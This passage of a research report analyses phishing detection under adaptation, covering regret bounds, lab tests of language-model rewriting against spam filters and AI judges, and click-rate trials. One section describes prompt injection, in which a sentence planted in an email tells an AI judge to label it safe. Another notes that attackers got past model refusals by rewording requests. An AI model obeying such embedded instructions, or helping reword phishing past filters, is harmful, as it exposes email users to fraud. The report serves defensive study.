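where |H| is the number of rules. A provider can also just try the rules one by one, which takes at most |H| − 1 mistakes. With a million rules, the better of the two guarantees is:

| Rewrites open to each sender (Δ) | Most mistakes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 165 |
| 1,000 | about 13,800 |
| 50,000 | about 691,000 |
| 73,000 or more | 999,999 |

For some sets of rules, every provider that doesn't randomise makes at least Δ − 1 mistakes, so no method without randomisation can always avoid the growth with Δ. A language model that offers ten phrasings for each of 20 sentences gives a sender 10²⁰ versions, far more than the table covers. A transformer detector is also chosen from far more than a million possible rules. With 60 million weights of 16 bits each, ln |H| is about 665 million, even if senders rewrite nothing.

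Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, prove that a provider who picks rules at random can keep the regret to the order of √(T × ln |H|) over T messages, whatever Δ is. For a million rules and five billion messages, that is about 263,000 extra mistakes, or 0.005% of the mail, again leaving out constants. One of their methods, for the case where a perfect rule exists, turns the filter off for about one message in 19,000 in this example, to see what senders write when they have no reason to adapt. This works only if senders know the filter is off, because a phisher who doesn't know will still send the disguised version.

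### When only the phisher rewrites

The factor Δ comes from honest senders, because the provider needs the low threshold of 1/(Δ + 2) only if an honest sender might look for a wording that passes. In email, most honest senders write one message and never learn that a filter exists.

If only phishers rewrite, the ordinary majority vote works again. When a phishing message gets through, every rule that would deliver that version is wrong, and when the provider blocks an honest message, every rule that would block it is wrong. Either way, that is at least half of the remaining rules. With a million rules, the provider makes at most 19 mistakes, the same limit as if nobody adapted, and it doesn't need to know which rewrites are possible.

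So a language model hurts the provider by making it less likely that a perfect rule exists. Ahmadi and colleagues cover the extreme case in which every message can become any other. If a perfect rule exists in that case, it must either deliver everything or block everything, so the provider makes at most one mistake. But such a rule exists only if the messages are all legitimate or all phishing.

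When no rule is perfect, write OPT for the number of mistakes the best one makes with senders reacting to it. The guarantee of Ahmadi and colleagues becomes

number of mistakes ≤ e × (Δ + 2) × (ln |H| + OPT)

where e is about 2.72. If only phishers rewrite, a standard weighted vote, which halves the weight of each rule that errs, keeps the number below about 2.4 × (log₂ |H| + OPT). Either way, the guarantee is only as good as OPT.

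### What low regret promises

A provider with low regret does nearly as well as the best fixed rule would have done under attack, but that rule may perform poorly. In the earlier example with unfamiliar links and a 1% base rate, flagging nothing produced as few errors as any detector. If false alarms and missed phishing count equally, a provider could therefore learn to let all the phishing through and still have no regret.

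Regret can also mislead if the provider calculates it from the messages that arrived. A rule that flags this month's padding words looks excellent in hindsight, but if the provider had used it, phishers would have padded with other words, as in the 2004 game. *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* (Chen, Liu and Podimata, 2019) proves that this measure can conflict completely with Stackelberg regret, which accounts for how phishers would have responded. In some cases, any provider with low regret on the messages received has a Stackelberg regret that grows in proportion to the amount of mail, and the reverse also happens. Low regret on last month's phishing is therefore weak evidence that retraining is working.

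### Who adapts faster

Most of these models assume that attackers respond at once to each new detector. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, let each side adapt at its own speed and find that the slower side ends up as the leader. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers do best by writing whatever gets past it. If the provider retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their messages once a week, a message that beats the current filter soon stops working, so spammers do best by choosing messages that will still work after the filter has responded.

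The difference can be large. In the parking example, a warden with a fixed route let the driver gain $4 a day. If the driver had to park on the same street for a month, the warden could check that street from the second day on, and the driver would gain almost nothing.

Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, simple learning methods lead to the equilibrium in which the side that adapts more slowly moves first. One condition is that the loss is convex in the model's parameters, which a transformer's isn't. They also prove that when the filter is a logistic regression and senders want the best possible score, both sides prefer the senders to move first.

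Fast retraining would also help against Lowd and Meek's search, because an attacker who needs twelve hours of test messages can't finish against a filter that changes every two hours. Lowd and Meek themselves asked whether knowledge that defeats a filter today would be "of any use tomorrow". But the campaign of 1 June reached its 67,000 recipients in under three hours, so a provider retraining every two hours could have deployed only one new detector before the campaign ended. An attacker who has a language model write each message afresh can change even faster, while the provider has to wait for someone to label the new messages.

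### Retraining on simulated attacks

A provider can also train its detector against a simulated attacker before real attackers respond, using the retraining loop that Li, Vorobeychik and Chen published in 2016. The loop adds the simulated attacker's disguised messages to the training set until no new ones turn up. Li and Vorobeychik explain why the loop comes with a guarantee in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (2018).

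When the loop stops, the training set already contains the best disguise of every message against the final detector. The training loss therefore includes the loss on all of these disguises, plus the loss on older ones, which can only increase the total. If each error adds at least 1 to the loss and the total is 30, the detector makes at most 30 errors on the original training messages after the simulated attack.

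This guarantee does not directly cover new messages, and it assumes that the simulated attacker finds the best disguise. Li and Vorobeychik use a search that changes one feature at a time and might get stuck, so they run it from several random starting points. If the search fails for 1% of the phishing messages, the limit on errors rises by about 1% of the number of those messages, plus an allowance for chance. In their tests, the failure rate fell quickly as they added starting points.

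The guarantee also fails if the provider restores the balance between phishing and legitimate mail by giving old disguises less weight. It also fails under the usual method of hardening neural networks, which alternates between generating attacks and making small updates to the network's weights.

In experiments on spam and handwritten digits, retraining did nearly as well as an exact method that computes the best detector, and it handled thousands of features where the exact method could handle only dozens. Retraining also remained effective when the real attacker differed from the simulated one, and it reduced accuracy on unaltered data only slightly.

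The guarantee that the retraining loop ends is of little practical use when one message has 10²⁰ versions. Even if each round added a million of them to the training data, covering them all could take 10¹⁴ rounds. The loop will end sooner if the detector learns something that all the versions share, but laboratory tests are needed to find out whether a transformer does so.

### Synonyms and conserved features

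A detector can learn only from the features it uses. Engineers often drop words that add little accuracy, but if a filter keeps "money" and drops "cash", a phisher who writes "cash" escapes it. A filter therefore needs more words under attack than on ordinary mail, as Li and Vorobeychik found in 2014 for all four kinds of classifier they trained on Enron emails.

One remedy is to treat interchangeable words, such as "money" and "cash", as a single feature. On the Enron emails this often beat the Stackelberg filters of Brückner and Scheffer by a clear margin, but it did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam. A slower method that computes the best filter against many simulated attackers beat all the alternatives on every collection, and it used more words as the attacker became stronger. A transformer may get part of the benefit without explicit grouping, since it tends to represent words with similar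 meanings by similar vectors.

At its limit, grouping leaves only the conserved features, the parts of an attack that can't change without defeating its purpose. A detector that checks only whether a message asks for a password through an unfamiliar site treats all 10²⁰ wordings of that request as the same message. The phisher can then escape only by giving up the request or the site, and either change has a high cost, as Hardt and colleagues assumed for links.

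Relying on conserved features causes false alarms, as in the earlier example with unfamiliar links. These features are most useful when they are rare in legitimate mail and already appear in the phisher's first message.

### Why card fraud is easier to model

In card fraud, the feature the bank most wants to examine, the payment amount, is also the fraudster's gain. In the strictest version of Roussillon and Loiseau's card-payment example, the detector limits an adaptive fraudster to about €70 per payment. A fraudster who wants to be sure of avoiding detection has to cut a €700 payment to €70, losing 90% of the gain, whereas a phisher may lose nothing by rewording a sentence.

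This also makes learning over time easier. Roussillon and Loiseau let the bank adjust its limit on the fraudster's average gain after each payment, once it learns whether the payment was fraudulent. The regret then grows in proportion to √T over T payments, and it depends on the range of possible gains, not the number of possible payments. In units of the largest payment in the data, €25,691, the bound on total regret is about 1.5 × √T. Over the whole data set this comes to €72 per payment, nearly as much as the average payment of €88, so the guarantee is weak at this scale. After 100 million payments, the bound would be under €4 per payment.

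If the provider knew what each message would earn the phisher, the same guarantee would apply to phishing, however many wordings a language model can produce. A bank can read the amount of a payment, but an email provider can only estimate what a message would earn the phisher.

Card fraudsters can also get around such a limit, for example by splitting €700 into ten payments of €70, which the model treats as ten separate attacks. But each payment gives the cardholder another chance to notice and cancel the card, whereas a phisher whose message is blocked can send another one.

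## Laboratory tests: language-model rewriting against text detectors

Experiments can test whether a transformer can learn what all the wordings of one phishing request have in common. In most published experiments, a language model writes or rewords each message once, without any information about the detector. In a few, the model receives feedback on which versions the detector caught. In even fewer, the defender retrains the detector on the versions it missed, as in the game models.

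### One rewrite against an old filter

SpamAssassin is a free filter that many mail servers have used for over twenty years. Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, tested it on a public collection of 2,399 spam messages. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo reword the body of each message once and keep its links. For comparison, they replaced suspicious words with milder ones from a fixed list. They ran both tests with the emails' original headers (the technical lines that record sender and route) and again with only a few basic headers. They counted only messages that SpamAssassin had caught before the change.

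| | Original headers | Minimal headers |
|---|---|---|
| Spam missed before any change | 38.3% | 91.0% |
| Caught spam that passes after word swaps | 0.4% | 0% |
| Caught spam that passes after one rewrite | 9.4% | 73.7% |

The paper's summary compares 73.7% with 0.4%, but these figures come from different columns. The 73.7% success rate represents 101 of 137 messages. The sample is small because the filter, without message headers, recognised only 189 of about 2,100 spam messages. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused to reword about a quarter of the messages it received. Counting refusals as failures lowers the success rate to 56%.

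With the original headers, more than 90% of the reworded spam still failed to pass, because the filter could identify much of it from the headers alone. A real spammer would send from a new server, so neither column matches a real attack. Josten and Weis ran no legitimate mail through the filter, so they could not measure its false positive rate. The test does show that one rewrite is far more effective than word swaps at evading a filter of this kind.

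### Ten detectors on the same messages

Chen and colleagues tested ten detectors on more recent mail for their 2025 survey of machine-written phishing. Five detectors came from academic papers and five, including SpamAssassin, from industry. They used each detector as released, without further training. Their main score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect detector, 0 for one that guesses at random and −1 for one that is always wrong.

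Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on machine-written emails than on emails written by people. The best academic detector, SecureNet, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The two sets of emails came from different sources, which may explain some of the drop.

A second comparison avoids this problem because all its rewrites start from the same 1,600 phishing messages. SecureNet scored 0.74 when the rewriter mainly swapped synonyms and 0.46 when a language model could rewrite fairly freely. ScamLLM, a transformer built to spot malicious requests to chatbots, fell from 0.57 to 0.01. Six of the ten detectors, including the ones that had been doing best, did worse on the free rewrites, but the other four did better, and SpamAssassin rose from 0.23 to 0.42.

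The free rewrites that got past SecureNet and the best industrial detector mentioned a login or account less often than the ones the detectors caught, by 36 to 38 percentage points, and asked the recipient to submit information less often, by 32 to 39 points. In theory, the requested action is a conserved feature, but its wording evidently isn't conserved. A rewriter can make the request too vague for the detector to recognise, though the recipient may not recognise it either.

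The choice of language model also matters. SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the phishing that DeepSeek wrote, while XGBoost, a detector that looks at features of writing style, caught 87.8%. But both had an MCC of about 0.20. If half the test messages were legitimate, that score means SecureNet flagged almost no legitimate mail and XGBoost flagged about 72% of it, so neither is usable on these messages.

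One of the academic detectors, based on the transformer T5, scored close to zero on both human-written and machine-written mail. According to *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026), the detector's developers had reported that it caught 98.96% of machine-written phishing. They had tested it on phishing aimed at the staff of one large organisation. A detector's score on its developers' own data is therefore a poor guide to its performance elsewhere, even when no one is trying to evade it.

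### Language models as judges

Hasan and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and xAI's Grok-3 could detect phishing emails that GPT-4o had reworded once in businesslike language. They started with 200 emails that all three models had caught and kept 189 usable rewrites. GPT-4o missed 4.2% of the rewrites, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 12.7% and Grok-3 missed none.

Grok-3 looks immune to rewriting, but in another part of the study it wrongly flagged 24.1% of 170 legitimate English emails, and a detector that flags too many emails is harder to evade. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 10.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 2.4%. When the researchers translated the legitimate emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi, Claude's false positive rate also rose to 24.1% on average, so its low rate in English may not help a provider with customers around the world.

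Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) report much better headline figures in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. They asked two models to rate how suspicious each of 381 emails was and counted a score above 50% as a detection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones. But only 18 of the 381 were legitimate, and a detector that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate emails on average would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 18.

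Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 43 of 53 ordinary phishing emails, all 301 that language models had written for particular people, real or invented, and all nine written by human experts. GPT-4o caught 69% of the ordinary phishing emails but only about 18% of the machine-written ones. Its average suspicion score was 24 for emails that Claude had written and 22 for legitimate ones, so a lower threshold would not have helped much.

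GPT-4o therefore missed 4% of machine-worded phishing in one test and 82% in the other. One likely reason is that the tests used different kinds of email. Hasan and colleagues reworded phishing that GPT-4o had already recognised, and a reworded email can still ask for a bank password. Heiding and colleagues had models write new emails based on each recipient's work or studies, and an email inviting a student to join a research project in their own field contains little to suspect.

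In a smaller test, Heiding and colleagues found that models did much better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked about its intention. With the first question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught every phishing email without false alarms, while Mistral flagged many legitimate emails. Claude often cited the sender's address as a reason for suspicion, so these results don't measure text detection alone.

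In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) compared Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most recent model in any of these tests, with Qwen-2.5-72B, an older model from Alibaba. A language model wrote six new versions of each of 3,300 real emails, varying the length and the organisation named, and both models labelled all 23,100 emails as phishing, spam or valid. Qwen did worse on the new versions than on the originals, while Gemini did as well or up to two points better.

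The table lists the language-model judges. The percentages in the last two rows are approximate and assume that each class contains a third of the emails. They count phishing labelled as valid and valid mail labelled as phishing, when the model saw only the subject and body.

| Detector | Test | Phishing missed | Legitimate mail flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Hasan and colleagues, reworded | 4.2% | 10.0% |
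| Claude Sonnet 4 | Hasan and colleagues, reworded | 12.7% | 2.4% |
| Grok-3 | Hasan and colleagues, reworded | 0% | 24.1% |
| GPT-4o | Heiding and colleagues, machine-written | 82% | 2 of 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Heiding and colleagues, machine-written | 0% | 0 of 18 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | Toth and colleagues, all versions | 15% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Toth and colleagues, all versions | 0.4% | 5% |

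Whether Gemini is a better detector than Qwen depends on the base rate. If 1% of a million messages are phishing, Gemini would catch nearly all 10,000 and wrongly flag about 51,000 legitimate messages, while Qwen would catch about 8,500 and wrongly flag about 3,700. When the models were also given the sender, links and attachment names, Gemini's false alarms in the test fell by almost half, to 215 emails, and it missed only 13 phishing emails. At that rate, it would still block about 28,000 legitimate messages per million.

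### Phishing that draws on earlier mail

In all the tests described so far, the attacker writes from outside the organization. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company in which attackers have taken over employees' accounts. Language models played Enron's staff, starting from the company's real emails, and some of them sent phishing emails to colleagues. There were eight phishing emails for every hundred legitimate ones. The detectors included two published models that other people had fine-tuned from DistilBERT.

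When the attacker wrote to a frequent contact without using any earlier mail, the two DistilBERT detectors had AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.85. When the attacker could draw on ten earlier emails, the AUROCs fell to 0.60 and 0.66. When other compromised accounts sent supporting messages, they fell as low as 0.49 and 0.45, so one detector scored phishing as slightly less suspicious than legitimate mail. The attackers had no feedback from the detectors.

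A third detector, which looks for signs of machine-written text, did no better than guessing in some of these tests, with an AUROC of 0.51. That isn't surprising, because language models also wrote most of the legitimate mail in the simulation. A detector trained on this company's mail might do better than the DistilBERT detectors, which were not. The result is still worrying, because mail from a compromised account also passes checks on the sender's address and history.

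### Instructions hidden in the email

Language-model judges are vulnerable to prompt injection. A judge receives the operator's instructions and the email as one stream of text, so a sentence in the email can act as an instruction to label it safe. Older detectors, such as naive Bayes filters and fine-tuned DistilBERT classifiers, don't have this weakness because they don't take instructions, though extra words can still shift their scores.

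Hasan and colleagues added one such instruction to 1,000 phishing emails. Grok-3 missed 12.3% of them, GPT-4o 4.2% and Claude Sonnet 4 1.3%. Hasan and colleagues call these attack success rates, but they include emails that the models would have missed anyway. On a set of the same 1,000 emails without the instruction and 1,000 legitimate ones, the models mislabelled 12%, 5% and 6% respectively. These figures combine missed phishing emails with legitimate emails flagged as phishing, so the instruction may have had a large effect or none.

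They also added six kinds of instruction, one at a time, to the 189 reworded emails.

| Detector | Missed after rewriting | Missed after rewriting plus a hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7% | 2.9% |
| Grok-3 | 0% | 1.6% |

The hidden instruction made the phishing easier to catch for two of the three models, perhaps because an email containing instructions on how to classify it is itself suspicious. But the researchers wrote the six instructions in advance and did not adapt them to the models, so an attacker who tried many variations and kept the ones that worked might do much better. The test also provides little evidence about systems in which the model does more than pick a label, such as those where it can release a message from quarantine.

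### When the attacker learns what gets through

The simplest way for an attacker to use feedback is to send several versions of a message and see which arrive. If each version's chance of getting through were independent of the others, an attacker would need six rewrites for a better than even chance of getting at least one past Claude Sonnet 4, and 17 to do the same against GPT-4o.

The results of Toth and colleagues suggest that versions of the same email tend to pass or fail together. Given only the subject and body, Qwen passed 1,190 phishing emails as valid, out of seven versions each of about 1,100 original emails. It missed all seven versions of 43 emails, which account for about 300 of the 1,190 misses. If every version had the same independent chance of passing, it would be extremely unlikely for all seven versions of even one email to get through.

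The remaining 890 or so must belong to at least 150 other emails, so at least 17% of the phishing emails had a version that passed. If versions of the same email had passed independently of one another, the figure would have been about 70%. Gemini classified 33 phishing emails as valid, so at most 33 of the 1,100 originals, or 3%, had a version that passed. However, the rewrites varied only the length and the names, and were not meant to evade a detector.

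In a more systematic attack, the rewriter improves on the versions that did best against the detector. Chen and colleagues catalogue many ways to produce phishing with language models, but few of these methods use a detector's decisions this way. They also note that studies of automated rewriting rarely compare it with a single rewrite, so it is unclear how much the extra rounds help.

Automated tools that change words or characters are older than language-model rewriting. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) tests a detector against four attacks from TextAttack, a software library for fooling text classifiers. Before the detector reads a message, the defence corrects misspellings and splits words that have been run together. This undoes tricks such as broken-up words, but correcting the spelling can't help against a fluent paraphrase.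 In a setting meant to resemble real use, the detector's accuracy is 94.26%, but its F-measure is 84.39%, which implies about 37 errors (missed phishing emails and false alarms) for every 100 phishing emails caught.

To measure how well a fixed transformer detects phishing from an adaptive attacker, researchers could have a language model reword phishing messages for, say, 50 rounds, using the detector's decisions as feedback. They would report the share of phishing missed after each round, with the false positive rate held at 0.1%. Few such results exist, so the figures for a single rewrite are probably best read as a lower limit on what an adaptive attacker can achieve against the same detector.

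### Retraining on rewritten phishing

The detector in *MultiPhishGuard* uses GPT-4o to examine the text, links and sender data of an email separately, and a small learned component sets the weight of each result. During training, another copy of GPT-4o rewrites phishing emails to get past the detector and receives feedback on which versions succeed. It also writes harmless emails that look like phishing, so that the system doesn't simply learn to flag more emails.

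| Training | Phishing missed | Legitimate mail flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Without the rewriter | 1.23% (12 of 979) | 6.00% (180 of 3,000) |
| With the rewriter | 0.20% (2 of 979) | 2.73% (82 of 3,000) |

Training against the rewriter improved the detector, mostly by reducing false alarms. But the researchers tested both versions only on ordinary emails from public collections, so the experiment doesn't show whether the detector can resist a rewriter. Training changes only the weights given to the three opinions and leaves GPT-4o the same, so the system can learn to give the links more weight than the text, but it can't learn to recognise new wording.

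In *PEEK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a generator based on Meta's Llama 3.1 to write phishing emails and a small neural network to tell them from real phishing, with each learning from the other. ChatGPT then kept only the emails it classified as phishing. The researchers looked for new patterns in these and used them to prompt the generator in the next round. Training detectors on the resulting emails raised their accuracy to over 88%, and to about 70% under attack.

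The small network learns to separate real phishing from imitations, which rewards the generator for realism rather than for evading a phishing detector. The ChatGPT check also discards every email it doesn't classify as phishing. Some of these probably weren't phishing, since only 21.4% of the output was usable before the training and 84.8% afterwards. But others may have been the most evasive emails, which matter most for a detector.

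The loop ran for only two rounds, partly to avoid overfitting. Few published experiments seem to run more than a handful of rounds, and *MultiPhishGuard* does not clearly report how many it used. The retraining loop with a guarantee needed 5 to 20 rounds even against a much simpler simulated attacker, and there is no evidence that a language model would run out of new disguises after two.

Eskandarian and colleagues trained detectors on emails written by people and on rewrites by commercial language models, including some that hide telltale words or add personal details. A small network with 4.5 million parameters, trained to imitate a transformer, came within 1 to 2.5 points of much larger transformers on a weighted F-measure and ran 80–95% faster. Such a small model should also be quicker and cheaper to retrain, which matters if the side that adapts more slowly ends up as the leader in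 the game. They tested only one round, without letting attackers respond to the detectors.

### What a rewrite costs

Josten and Weis paid $2.45 to reword 1,443 emails, or 0.17 cents each. At that price, having a language model write the 10,000 test messages that Lowd and Meek's attacker needed against one of the Hotmail filters would cost $17. Heiding and colleagues paid about four cents per email, which included searching the web for information about the recipient.

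Comparing this with the 2004 game, in which the attacker gains 20 points for a delivered message and loses 1 for each word changed, requires converting points into money. Heiding and colleagues assume that 2.35% of clicks lead to a successful phish, a rate they borrow from online marketing, and that each successful phish earns $136. Their automated emails achieved a 54% click rate, so a delivered message is worth about $1.72, or 8.6 cents per point.

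| What the attacker does | Cost | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|
| Changes one word in the 2004 game | 8.6 cents | 1 |
| Has a language model reword the message | 0.17 cents | 0.02 |
| Has a language model research the recipient and write a new message | 4 cents | 0.5 |

Rewording a whole message therefore costs about a fiftieth of the game's price for changing one word. The value of a delivered message is a rough guess, and most bulk phishing surely earns less. Even at a value of 17 cents, a complete rewrite would cost only 0.2 points. The price is also the same regardless of how many words change, as the 2004 equilibrium theorem assumes.

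Attackers can also send one rewrite to thousands of people, which makes its cost per recipient negligible, although identical copies are easier for a provider to spot. Filters block domains that send too much email, so attackers have to keep buying new ones. Heiding and colleagues estimate that these domains cost about one cent per email, which is six times as much as the rewording. A detector that forces phishers to change domains more often may therefore raise their costs more than one that forces them to reword their emails.

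Refusals by language models could make attacks harder. Josten and Weis found that GPT-4o rejected nearly 95% of the requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo had mostly accepted. But with a differently worded request, Hasan and colleagues got usable rewrites of 189 out of 200 phishing emails from GPT-4o, and Heiding and colleagues got past the models' safeguards without much trouble. Refusals probably don't add much work for an attacker who is willing to try again.

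Screening 100,000 messages costs the provider between $3 and $10 at the prices Malik and colleagues measured for language-model detectors. If 1% of the messages are phishing, rewording those 1,000 costs the attacker $1.70. The amounts are similar, but the provider also has to screen all the legitimate mail and can't reuse the results.

### Old mail and untested lures

The emails in these experiments are often old. The spam that Josten and Weis used was almost twenty years old, the Enron emails date from around 2000, and two other popular collections of legitimate mail date from 2007 and 2008. *MultiPhishGuard* includes 402 phishing emails from 2024, but all its legitimate emails come from these older collections. A detector could do well on that part of the test just by labeling recent-looking emails as phishing.

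Language-model judges may have been trained on the public email collections, labels included, because these have been online for years. Toth and colleagues also used 300 private emails donated by volunteers. Given only the subject and body, Qwen did significantly worse on these than on the public emails. Gemini did about equally well on both. Qwen may have memorized some of the public emails, or the private ones may have been harder.

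The test emails can also be too easy to classify in ways that are hard to notice. Where sender or link data was missing, Toth and colleagues had a language model fill it in, and they required fake or lookalike domains for phishing emails but allowed real ones for legitimate emails. This is reasonable, but it gives the detector a clear signal that would be missing if a phisher wrote from a compromised account. Labels can be wrong too. One email labeled as phishing, which Gemini repeatedly classified as harmless, was a genuine inquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

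None of the rewriting experiments tested whether people would still fall for the reworded emails. Josten and Weis measured only how similar each rewrite was in meaning to its original, using a score like that of Benfield and colleagues, and the average was about 0.8. GPT-3.5 Turbo made the spam less aggressive, and the free rewrites that got past detectors in the 2025 benchmark mentioned logins less often. An email with less pressure and a vaguer request may arouse less suspicion, or it may simply get fewer replies. In the game models, any lost replies are part of the manipulation cost, and they may be most of it because rewording costs only 0.17 cents.

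## Trials on people: what a rewritten lure gains or loses

A phisher gains from a rewritten message only if people still fall for it. Researchers can test this by sending people simulated phishing and counting the clicks.

### The same request from two writers

*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial that comes closest to isolating the effect of wording. Lateral phishing comes from inside an organisation, usually from an account that the attacker has taken over. The trial used a large public university's regular phishing exercises, in which the security team sent simulated phishing to 9,129 employees without asking for their consent. The messages bypassed the university's filters by arrangement, so the click rates don't measure detection.

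A communications professional and OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote emails from the same instructions. The researchers then slightly adjusted the professional's drafts so that both versions matched in sender, subject, personalisation and urgency. They recorded who clicked the link and who then entered data on the linked page.

| Pretext | Clicked: professional | Clicked: GPT-4 | Entered data: professional | Entered data: GPT-4 |
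|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request from the recipient's supervisor | 21.7% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Glasses for a coming solar eclipse | 6.7% | 10.3% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| Job offer from an unknown colleague | 4.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| All three | 10.9% | 12.2% | 4.8% | 5.4% |

Bethany and colleagues mark the overall difference in clicks as significant, but their t-value is 1.84 and the usual two-sided test requires 1.96. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's advantage over the professional runs from −0.1 to 2.5 percentage points. Under Heiding and colleagues' assumptions about phishing income, a click is worth about $3.20, so even the low end of that interval would cost the phisher less than 0.3 cents per message. Machine-written emails therefore seem no less persuasive here. However, the trial compared only three pairs of texts, and the eclipse emails account for the whole difference,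 so another set of texts might have favoured the professional.

The pretext mattered far more than the writer. The supervisor's request got 21.5% of recipients to click, and the job offer got 4.7%. Half of those who clicked on the supervisor's request then entered data, compared with less than a quarter for the job offer. A detector that forced phishers to give up their best pretext would therefore hurt them much more than one that forced them to reword it.

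### Messages written for one person

A language model can also write a different message for each recipient. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues ran the largest test of this, described in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They collected the addresses of 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, and ran the trial as part of the university's mandatory awareness training. A week before the first message, the employees received training material and a warning that simulated phishing was coming. A message succeeded if the recipient clicked its link. The university put the sending server on its spam filter's list of trusted senders, so these messages also reached inboxes without having to evade the filter.

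For 3,310 people, a program searched the web for each person's email address and downloaded the top results. Language models then summarised the pages and wrote an email based on the summary. A researcher did the same by hand for another 100 people, spending at most seven minutes on each. Everyone else got a generic message, either a password notice modelled on earlier training or a survey invitation written by GPT-4o. The table gives clicks as a share of delivered messages.

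| Message | Clicked: all recipients | Clicked: only people with information online |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, written by a researcher | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Personal, written by language models | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by GPT-4o | 3.7% | 6.8% |
| Generic, written by people | 4.1% | 4.9% |

Among people with information about them online, machine-written personal messages had 1.5 to 2.1 times the click rate of generic ones, which is a large effect. The headline finding, that personalisation almost triples the click rate, is higher because the personal messages went only to people with information online, while most of the generic ones went to people without any, who clicked less.

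Longer profiles did not make the personal messages more effective. Among the third of recipients with the longest profiles, 6.3% clicked on the personal message and 5.5% on a generic one. Among the rest, 12.4% clicked on the personal message and 6.0% on a generic one. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased more and kept fewer concrete details when profiles were long. People with long profiles may also be warier, and the generic groups are too small to rule that out.

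The researcher's messages did more than twice as well as the models' messages, but the models were small open ones run on the team's own hardware, the largest with 14 billion parameters. Stronger models might close the gap. In the trial by Heiding and colleagues, emails written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did as well as those written by people.

That trial had 101 participants, recruited through campus flyers and university email groups for a $5 reward. The researchers told them to expect "targeted marketing emails" and did not mention phishing or click tracking. A click again counted as success. The click rate was 12% for a control message adapted from real spam, 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails, and 56% for automated emails that a person had checked and could edit.

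Each group had about 25 people, so the experts and the machine could differ by as much as 28 points in either direction. The control differed from the other emails in topic, sender and personalisation, so the jump from 12% to 54% can't be attributed to wording. The participants had signed up to receive emails and had not been warned about phishing, which probably explains much of the difference between 54% here and 10% in Braunschweig.

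Unlike the two university exercises, this trial did not exempt its messages from the recipients' ordinary filters. The filters blocked none of the machine-written emails. They did block some of the spam intended as a control, so the researchers toned down its text until it passed.

### What personalisation costs

Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 on 4,010 personalized emails, or 3 cents each, close to the 4 cents in the other trial. Each email took 45 seconds on one graphics processor. At a 10.4% click rate, the emails cost 29 cents per click. The seven minutes the researcher spent on each email would cost about $4 at the average US wage, or $17 per click. At the global average wage of $2.25 an hour that Heiding and colleagues use, the cost would be about $1.08 per click. In Braunschweig, people clicked on the human-written lures more often, but each click cost much more.

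At $3.20 per click, the extra clicks from personalisation are worth roughly 15 cents per message, five times what the personalisation costs. For the people with the longest profiles, the extra clicks are worth just under 3 cents per message, so the phisher would roughly break even.

The lower click rate also reduces the earlier estimate of what a delivered message is worth, from $1.72 at a 54% click rate to about 33 cents at 10.4%. On the scale of the 2004 game, where a delivered message earns 20 points, rewording then costs 0.1 points and personalising about 2. Both costs are still small, but the cost of personalising is no longer negligible.

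Heiding and colleagues estimate that building a system like theirs also has a fixed cost of 260 hours of work, worth about $16,000. With their middle estimate of how many clicks lead to money, the system pays for itself after about 9,900 recipients at a 54% click rate, or about 66,000 at 10.4%.

### The trial that is missing

Nobody had reworked the machine-written emails in these trials to get past a detector. The game models depend on the click rate of messages that an attacker has changed until they pass, which no published email trial appears to have measured. The softened control message comes closest, but nobody sent the original version for comparison. Czybik and colleagues also describe a 2025 system in which one language model rewrites a phishing email until another no longer flags it. Its developers had people rate the results but did not send them to targets.

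The missing trial is feasible. Researchers could send an original lure to one random group and an evasive rewrite to another, after arranging for both emails to be delivered. Detecting a fall in the click rate from 11% to 9% would take about 3,500 people per group, and both university exercises were that large.

The closest evidence is about web pages. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, altered phishing pages until they got past a detector, then showed screenshots to 470 people recruited online. The participants knew the study was about phishing and judged whether each page was genuine. Half saw ordinary phishing pages and half saw evasive ones.

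| Phishing page | Recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Evasive, through changes to images, background or password box | 50–56% |
| Evasive, through added typos | 85% |
| Made by real phishers, had evaded a commercial detector | 63% |

Three of the four kinds of alteration did not measurably reduce a phishing page's ability to fool people, but typos made it much less effective. The real phishers' pages also fooled fewer people than ordinary phishing pages, although they were different pages and may have been worse made.

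### Whether evasion weakens a lure

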